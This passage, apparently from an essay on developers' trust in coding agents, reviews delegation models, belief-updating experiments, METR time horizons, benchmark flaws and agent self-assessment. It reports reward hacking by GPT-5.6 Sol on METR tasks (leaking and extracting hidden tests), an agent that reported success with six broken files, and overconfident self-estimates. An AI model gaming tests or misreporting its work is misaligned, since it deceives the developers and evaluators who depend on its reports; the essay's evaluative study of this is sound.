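Suppose the vendor now releases a better model. Gans assumes that it is at least as good as the old one at every task, and that a result on one task is no evidence about tasks beyond a certain distance from it. The user keeps their old beliefs and sees results only from tasks they delegate. If two possible releases perform identically on and near everything the user has tried, but one is far better at distant tasks, the user gets the same feedback from both, forms the same beliefs and delegates the same work. They don't benefit from the extra improvement until they try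 something outside the familiar area, which they may never do.

Gans also proves that if the new model does better than expected on a task the user already delegates, the user's estimate of the error falls for similar tasks too, and some that were just outside the safe set may now be inside it. The effect is larger when the surprise is bigger, the tasks are more alike and the feedback is less noisy. A developer who delegates only work that the agent already did almost perfectly will therefore learn little from an upgrade, because the results can't be much better than she expected. If she had been giving it 20-file refactorings that failed a third of the time, she would soon notice when they stopped failing, and might try 40 files next.

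### Whether the trap fits coding work

The model is purely theoretical, so its relevance to coding depends on its assumptions. The least realistic one is that users learn only from their own delegated tasks. A developer who never gives her agent a migration can still read the release notes, watch a colleague's agent finish one, or review a change that an agent wrote. Gans allows for this to some extent, suggesting that vendors could pair a new AI model with "salient evidence of improvement". Such news has the same weakness as a vendor's success stories, since it doesn't show whether the developer's own refactoring will work. It may still give her a reason to try, which is all she needs to get out of the trap.

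Real updates also make some things worse, as with the image bug in GPT-6 Sol. Gans deliberately assumes this doesn't happen, to show that improvements can go unused even when updating is perfectly safe, and notes that slow adoption could otherwise be sensible. So some of the caution that looks like a trap is justified, and developers also have to recheck work they already delegate.

In the model, feedback is noisy, but the errors average out. A developer who misses faults counts some failures as successes, so her errors all go in one direction. Her safe set can then grow to include tasks that the agent does badly, which is the opposite of the trap.

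Discounting old evidence may not help a cautious user as much as the Beta–Bernoulli example suggests. Once she trusts her old results less, she is less sure about the tasks she already delegates, so she widens her safety margin and may delegate less. For discounting to help, she also needs to be willing to try the agent where a failure would do little harm. That is easier in software than in medicine or law, since a developer can run an agent on a copy of the code and delete the result.

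The assumption that people generalise only to nearby tasks is one that psychologists can test, and it turns out to be wrong.

### Beliefs that spill over between tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant for three unrelated tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it got 30% of the grammar questions right, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. Participants did ten questions of each kind, in varying order. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

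People carried some of their belief about the AI from one job to the next. Those who ended one job with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3.0 points higher, or 4.3 points higher without adjusting for lasting differences between people. Their starting belief depended on their impression of the AI, and once the researchers accounted for that impression, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier job had no further predictive value.

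Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. The participants knew they were dealing with one system, and a system that is good at one task is often good at others. A general impression is therefore a reasonable starting point for a new task, before seeing any results. But relying on that impression for long is risky when the system is as uneven as this one.

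Suppose a new model raised a developer's estimate of its success rate on bug fixes from 60% to 90%. With carry-over of this size, her estimate for migrations would also rise by about 9 to 13 points, whether or not the model had improved at them. That might persuade her to try a migration, so carry-over can weaken Gans's trap. But her new confidence about migrations would be based entirely on bug fixes, so a bad week of bug fixes could just as easily put her off migrations that the agent does well.

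Beliefs also predicted delegation. When Biswas and colleagues analysed beliefs and self-confidence together, a 10-point higher belief in the AI was associated with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer, and 10 points more self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. Before people had seen the AI do anything, their estimates were already about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

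Within each job, people updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as an ideal learner would. The researchers worked out the ideal for each person by asking, at the start of the job, what they would believe after a single correct or incorrect answer. The less someone expects one answer to change their mind, the more imaginary attempts their prior is equivalent to.

The experiment does not include an upgrade, the event that matters most to developers. The AI's accuracy stayed fixed throughout each job, and nobody told participants that a new version had arrived. The experiment therefore does not measure how much people discount their old results when they know the tool has changed.

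### When beliefs do not move at all

An average speed of one half could mean that everyone adjusts too little every time, or that people usually leave their belief alone and occasionally change it by about the right amount. In August 2026 the same researchers reanalyzed their data to find out which. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that people left their estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. Among answers where the estimate did change, the speed was 0.95 of the ideal, compared with 0.49 across all answers.

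We can't conclude that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention because, as the researchers point out, selecting the cases in which beliefs moved also selects the larger movements. Someone whose estimate stayed flat may still have learned something. They may have rounded, got tired, or changed their mind by too little to bother moving the slider. Often they had little reason to move it. An ideal learner whose estimate is 60%, with a prior worth ten attempts, goes up by less than 4 points after the first correct answer and by only about 2 after the tenth.

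Rounding doesn't explain everything, though. Some participants never changed their estimate within any of the three jobs. Their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a job, while everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Both groups had seen equally surprising results. Biswas and colleagues also found that neither AI literacy nor a taste for demanding thought separately predicted who would keep the same estimate throughout a job.

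Surprise was the clearest trigger for people to change their estimates of the AI's accuracy. For someone who expected the AI to be right 90% of the time, the odds of changing that estimate were nearly three times as high after a wrong answer as after a right one. People also changed their estimates slightly more often on the first three questions of a job (36–37% of the time) than on later ones (about 29–33%).

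If developers behave in the same way, they might not notice an upgrade that makes an agent slightly better at everything. Suppose the agent used to succeed at 85% of a developer's bug fixes and now succeeds at 95%. Most results look the same as before, and she expected each success anyway. To notice the improvement, she would have to see that failures had become rarer, which is hard without keeping count. A single spectacular failure in the same month would be far more likely to change her view of the agent.

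### Judging an AI as if it were a colleague

People also have to decide which tasks a result is relevant to. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, using questions from 79 standard AI tests on subjects such as law, literature and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

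For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the AI's answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about the other. This looks more like Gans's assumption than the spillover that Biswas and colleagues found, although one answer is much weaker evidence than ten. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance was 46% when the AI had got the first question wrong and 32% when it had got it right. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour did little to raise people's confidence that the AI could answer a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them more likely to revise that confidence.

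This way of generalising can lead a more capable model to give worse results in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the second model solve the advanced problems will naturally give it the simpler ones too, and get wrong answers, whereas a user of the first model would give it only arithmetic.

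To test whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models with the beliefs people would form after seeing one answer. For a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who needed 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392. The gap between those two scores is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the models are all very old now. The result is better evidence that the problem can occur than that stronger models generally have it.

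Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect an AI that can do hard calculus to manage easy calculus because they judge it as they would judge a person. That works well for people. For example, if a strong engineer fails 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while a weak engineer fails 20% and 80%, the weak engineer is twice as likely to fail a hard task but ten times as likely to fail an easy one. A failure on an easy task is therefore much stronger evidence that an engineer is weak. It makes sense to treat an easy mistake as damning and a hard success as impressive, provided that the tasks people find easy are also easy for whoever is doing them.

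Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. Its failure on an easy problem was therefore no more informative about its ability than its failure on a hard one. The 911 people who predicted its performance still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, although this effect was about half as strong as when others predicted a person's performance. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

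The researchers then had 117 participants each make 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and showed them the result each time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while a person succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up with this policy, and 34% chose the AI for everything. When it was presented as a "black box" with no human features, the figures were 73% and 15%.

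Most people in both groups therefore learned that the AI was better at one kind of problem than the other. This is encouraging, but coloured labels sorted the problems into the two relevant kinds for them, and they saw every result immediately. A developer has to work out for herself that "refactorings with no tests for failed transactions" is the category that matters. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI (2023)* reports the less encouraging result that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

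Judging an AI by human standards can also put people off a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. The mistakes were equally useless, but some were the kind a person might make and others were bizarre. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, a reasonable mistake would be to explain where to install it, and a bizarre one would be to recommend baby food. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, but 39% of parents asked for a link to it after seeing the bizarre mistakes, compared with 49% after the reasonable ones.

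Not every experiment finds this effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people use an AI to generate diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of either the easier or the harder ones. More errors led to less use, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment may have missed a small difference, or people may react differently when deciding whether to keep using a tool than when predicting its next answer.

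None of these four research teams used coding tasks, and developers can probably be expected to do better because they know their own field, they use the same tool for months, and many have heard that its abilities are uneven. How hard a task is for a person is also a better guide in coding than it was in the maths test, since agents do fail more often at long tasks. But it misleads developers when a task is hard for people and easy for agents, or the reverse. A person converting 200 files gets bored and careless, while an agent may convert the last file as accurately as the first. Someone who has worked on the payments team for a year easily remembers an unwritten rule about refunds, but an agent that has never encountered the rule can't apply it.

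Dreyfuss and Raux's model also covers AI that keeps improving. In it, people adopt AI later than they should because they see its mistakes on easy tasks as signs of low ability. Once they adopt it, they use it too widely, including for tasks that humans still do better. The payments developer could do the same. Any engineer on her team would have remembered the failed transactions, so the April mistake looks like incompetence, and she may keep doing refactorings by hand long after the agent could do them. When it eventually converts all 200 files without a fault, she may give it a migration across several services the same afternoon.

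## What benchmarks say about the upper limit

By October the payments developer has seen an agent attempt her refactoring once, and that agent ran an older model. Other people have tested newer models on hundreds of standard tasks, and their results might give her the prior that her own limited record can't. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Most benchmarks produce a percentage, which is hard to apply to a particular job. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, but she can't work out from that whether a three-week refactoring is harder or easier than the tasks in it. The time horizon is an attempt to put models and jobs on one scale, measured in hours of human work.

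### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with self-contained instructions and a result that a program can score. METR first times skilled professionals, whom it pays to do the tasks as fast as they can with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents get. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

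METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the remaining steps. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%.

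A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, but people often mistake it for how long an agent can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon might need only 20 minutes for a two-hour task. People also mistake running time for a time horizon. When Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 worked for days, nobody can convert that running time into a horizon without knowing how long a person would have needed.

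The human times are less reliable than they look. METR's professionals are new to each task, so it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. The payments developer knows her service well, so a job that would take her fifteen working days might take a contractor a month, and would therefore be longer on METR's scale. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The estimated speed of progress was much less sensitive, with the horizons' doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variant.

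### From 50% to 95%

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 50% of the time on 14.5-hour tasks and 80% of the time on tasks of 1 hour 3 minutes. These two points determine the curve. Halving the longer task about 3.8 times gives the shorter one, and the odds of success rise from 1 to 4. β is therefore ln(4)/3.8, or about 0.37, so each halving multiplies the odds of success by about 1.44.

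A 95% chance means odds of 19 to 1. If each halving multiplies the odds by 1.44, going from even odds to 19 to 1 takes about eight halvings, which reduces 14.5 hours to a little over 3 minutes.

| Time a person needs | Opus 4.6's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 3.3 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour 3 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 74% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% |
| 120 hours | 25% |

A developer who hears "14.5 hours" and hands over a day's work at a time should expect the tool to fail almost half the time. For the two-hour task in the break-even example, a 74% success rate is high enough if a missed fault means 600 minutes of lost time. If a missed fault means 6,000 minutes, 74% is too low with the basic 20-minute check but high enough with the 40-minute check.

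The 95% figure deserves very little confidence. If the true 80% horizon were twice as long, the 95% horizon would be more than four times as long, about 14 minutes. On 3 March, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. Using 12 hours in the calculation and keeping the 80% figure unchanged makes the curve steeper and lengthens the 95% horizon to 4.1 minutes, even though the model hasn't changed. Extending the February curve to 99% gives a horizon of 9 seconds, which is too short for almost any software task.

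Direct evidence also indicates that the curve has the wrong shape in this range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length made almost no difference to how hard it was for AI. The February curve puts Opus 4.6's success rate at 96% on two-minute tasks and 86% on half-hour tasks, but Fithian's results imply that the two rates should be nearly the same. A developer who cut her tasks from 30 minutes to 3, hoping to raise the success rate from 86% to 95%, might gain very little.

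METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. If one short task in twenty has a faulty scoring script that rejects every answer, no model can score above 95% on the short tasks.

### The same model on the same task

METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate is therefore an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of completing each one.

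This changes how much a developer can learn from one attempt. Suppose the agent gets half its attempts right on the mixed third. It then has a 50% chance on a task picked at random. If it fails, the task is probably one it never gets right, and its chance on a second attempt drops to 17%. If it succeeds, the chance rises to 83%. The Beta–Bernoulli formula with a uniform prior, which assumes nothing about tasks of this kind, gives less extreme figures of 33% and 67%. So if the same model is run again with the same instructions after a failure, it will probably fail again. The April failure was fairly strong evidence about Opus 4.7, but the developer's decision in October is about another model.

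Even a small failure rate matters when a job is useful only if every part works. An agent with an independent 97% chance of getting each part right will complete a five-part job correctly only 86% of the time. In April the agent converted 194 of 200 files correctly, which is also 97%, and the developer still had to discard the whole change.

### Where the measurement gives out

To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. When METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, the number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most of it. In May METR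 added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Estimates of the upper limit are very uncertain. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task might have moved the original estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt them, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it.

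Changing the tasks also changes the results for the same model. On the larger test, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of these shifts lie within the old confidence intervals, but readers who compare one model's old figure with another's new one could easily mistake a change of test for progress.

Cheating causes a different problem. The time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how runs with cheating are treated. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or breaks the rules of the task to score better. In one case, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from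 any public model it had tested with the same standard harness.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out is especially damaging because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

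Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a developer, since code that passes the tests by cheating is no use to her. But METR could apply that rule only because people and software searched the runs for exploits. If an agent games the tests in her repository, she sees a passing test suite and perhaps a report of success. Unless she checks as thoroughly as METR did, Sol's results will look to her like the bottom row of the table until something breaks.

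### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Even people who follow these measurements for a living have trouble keeping up. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published predictions for the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate would reach just under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the central forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

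Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. Its horizon was estimated at 12 hours, so half the growth forecast for the year had apparently happened by February. Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was noisy, but simpler evidence also supported it. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, four of them reliably. Cotra now found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

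*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next large update, came out on 20 November and reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one human working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the report is right, the January forecast was too low, as Cotra said, but a working week of about 40 hours is still at the edge of the forecast's stated range, and the correction in March may have overshot. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks again by then.

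Cotra noticed the error after seven weeks because the forecast was a specific number that could be compared with the new result. Most developers have never written down what they expect a tool to do, so they have no forecast to check. They can keep an impression formed in January until December, when the horizon would be about eight times as long if it doubled every 3.6 months.

The November update also included work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Coding is easier to measure and train for because a program can check whether a test passes, but much of what a team wants from code also requires judgement.

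### Passing the tests and getting merged

METR studied that gap by asking maintainers of open-source projects to review code written by agents. The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source repositories. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and an automated grader runs tests on it. A score of 60% means that the model's patches passed the tests for 60% of the issues, which doesn't necessarily mean that it can resolve 60% of such issues.

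METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The automated grader had passed 265 of them. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the grader rejects good work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. Without knowing who or what had written each patch, they either accepted it or asked for changes and gave their main reason.

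The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been merged the first time. Reviewers differ and standards change, so METR reports the agents' results relative to that 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The average merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the average benchmark score, or 35 points below without the adjustment.

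Some of those patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Newer models' failures were mostly less serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, but GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than that of Anthropic's models.

In the break-even formula, the reason for a rejection can determine whether delegating saves time, even when the benchmark score is the same. In the two-hour task above, briefing and checking take 30 minutes, and each failure adds an average of 168 minutes. Suppose the agent scores 60% on the benchmark, but only half of the attempts that pass the tests are fit to merge. If the other half need just 15 minutes of tidying, delegating takes an average of 30 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.4 × 168, or about 102 minutes, which is still less than the 120 minutes by hand. If they contain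 real faults, delegating takes 30 + 0.7 × 168, or about 148 minutes, and the developer should do the work herself.

METR does not claim from this result that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their patches after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the style complaints. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they might have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers one harness and a fifth of one benchmark, and its human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average. Merge rates also seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year and is no longer statistically significant when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release.

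The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so a developer can't assume the 24-point gap holds for Opus 5.5. The gap could now be smaller because models write better code, or larger because training on automatic tests has made them better specifically at passing tests. She can still use the distinction between a patch that passes the tests and one that her team would accept.

### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

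The maintainers' review makes models look worse than their scores. Faulty tasks can also make scores too low, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, which it had abandoned because of design flaws and because models had seen some of its material in training. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited the tasks.

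An automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks. Agents based on OpenAI's Codex then investigated each flagged task inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

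Some of the broken tasks fail correct work because their tests require details, such as a particular way of implementing a feature, that the instructions omit or even contradict. Others have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers found this second problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in only 4.1%.

If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. The top score of 80.3% therefore means that the model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes may be legitimate, since a capable model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. Others may be incomplete fixes that pass weak tests, or answers that the model had seen in training. From the score alone, nobody can tell whether it overstates or understates the model's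 real capability.

Something similar happens in private repositories, where teams rarely audit their tests. The payments service's tests had low coverage, in the terms of OpenAI's audit. A fragile test that checks the exact wording of a log message would have the opposite effect, because a developer who counted its failures against the agent would underestimate the agent's ability.

### From a public score to a private codebase

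A few companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which are much closer to the developer's situation than any benchmark. On 18 November OpenAI released *Research acceleration* (2026), about how its researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That amounts to a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours on real work, whereas METR's tasks suggested about 40 hours in the same week. Results within the company also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

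The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the 80% horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure (about 12 minutes) and 41 times as long as Google's (about 9 minutes). The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of using METR measurements of these models. Some in-house tasks may also have been impossible as set. But the 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks doesn't depend on Naam's conversion, and it is also far below what one would expect from the benchmark. A smaller test by the research group Epoch AI had a similar outcome. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

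Even for comparing models, a benchmark that resembles the work is more useful. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's general index by subject. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but lost on software engineering, 164 to 167. Gaps between kinds of work can be far larger. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. Those models are old now, but developers should still not expect an agent's coding score to show how well it can click through a web page to check its work.

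The first difficulty with the payments refactoring is deciding how long a task it is. As a single 120-hour job, it is four times as long as the hardest tasks in the test that produced the February curve, and Opus 4.6 has a 25% chance of success on that curve. But METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up. The refactoring consists of 200 similar files that take about 36 minutes each. The same curve gives a success rate of 84% for tasks of that length, which would leave about 31 broken files. In April a slightly newer model broke six. The files aren't independent, since an agent that has worked out the pattern once can repeat it, and all six failures came from one misunderstanding. Most of the job is probably easy and a small part of it hard, and time horizons can't measure how hard that part is.

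Cotra's evidence gives some reason for optimism here. Agents had already built a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, because the goal was so precisely specified. In a refactoring the old code specifies the goal, since the new version has to behave in the same way. On the other side, rules that exist only in the team's heads are missing from that specification, and public benchmarks contain few tasks that depend on them. (A team can build its own private test set from past work to cover such rules.)

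So a benchmark can reasonably give her a prior, if she gives it little weight. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 25% for Opus 5.5, weighted as four imaginary attempts, and counts the April failure as a fifth of an attempt because it came from an older model. Her estimate is then 1/4.2, or 24%. That is above the 13% she needs if she is sure to catch every fault, but below the 33% she needs if she would miss one in ten. If she believes that the newer model and the precise specification justify starting at 40%, her estimate is 1.6/4.2, or 38%, and trying again is worthwhile in both cases. One success of her own would also raise the lower estimate to 38%, so a single result from her codebase could matter as much as the choice between the two starting figures.

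## Whether an agent can report its own limits

The payments developer could also ask Opus 5.5 to estimate, before it starts, its chance of converting all 200 files correctly, and to report when it finishes whether it did. Asking takes seconds, and unlike a benchmark score, the answer is about her own codebase. But in April, Opus 4.7 reported that everything worked when six files were broken.

### Overconfidence and discrimination

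An overconfident agent reports chances of success that are too high on average. An agent with poor discrimination reports similar chances for tasks it will complete and tasks it will fail. Lee and See make a similar distinction between calibration and resolution in human trust.

An overconfident agent can still be useful if its estimates help a developer choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose an agent estimates its chances of completing ten two-hour tasks, giving 90% to five of them and 80% to the rest. It then completes four of the first five and one of the others, so its average estimate was 85% but its success rate is 50%. A developer who kept a record would learn that the agent completes about 80% of the tasks it rates at 90%, and about 20% of those it rates at 80%. Since the break-even rate for low-stakes tasks is 46%, she should delegate the first kind and do the second herself. By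 the earlier formula, the ten tasks then take her 918 minutes, compared with 1,140 if she delegates them all and 1,200 if she does them all by hand. An agent that answered "50%" every time would be right on average, but its estimates wouldn't help her decide which tasks to delegate.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) defines it, for a similar test, as the chance that a randomly chosen task from the good group has a higher estimate than one from the bad group, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The example has 25 possible pairs of a completed task and a failed one. The completed task has the higher estimate in 16 pairs and the same estimate in eight, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.8.

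*Last Step Matters* (2026) points out that rescaling an agent's estimates doesn't change its discrimination score if the estimates stay in the same order. A developer who has a record of the agent's estimates and results can therefore correct overconfidence with arithmetic, but not poor ranking, so discrimination is more important to know about.

### Estimates before the work, and after failures

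*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models. In the first, each model had to estimate its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before trying it, after a warning that failure would have serious consequences. Every model's estimates were too high overall. Most models still gave somewhat higher estimates for the problems they could solve than for those they couldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at telling these problems apart. Claude models were a partial exception. Their overconfidence fell steadily as they became more capable, and they seemed to get better at telling the problems apart, although most were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

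The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a wrong one, and it could decline any of them. The model had an even chance of being able to solve each problem, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation. After all nine, every model still predicted it would solve more than half the problems. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more anyway. By the fifth contract it accepted about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and earned roughly nothing. Where profits grew, they grew mostly because models declined more contracts, and the models hardly got better at telling which problems they could solve.

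The models' choices were largely consistent with the chances of success they stated. That is some reason to take the numbers seriously, but it also means an overconfident agent will start jobs it should decline. The models could learn from their failures only because they had the record in context. A coding agent in a new session has no record of a failure in April unless the developer adds it to the project file.

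### Estimates during and after the work

Reading the code and trying something did not reliably help agents judge their chances in the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, who had expected it to. Ten models worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate after every action. Only four, all from OpenAI, ranked tasks by their chance of success significantly better at the end than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their ranking improved at first and then deteriorated as the estimates for the failing tasks caught up. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

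Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used somewhat newer models and a harder set of tasks, 100 from SWE-bench Pro. They had a second copy of each model estimate the chance of success before and after the work. Before the work, this copy could read the repository but not run anything. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. In a variant, they told it to look for bugs first. The table shows average estimates, some calculated from the gaps reported in the paper.

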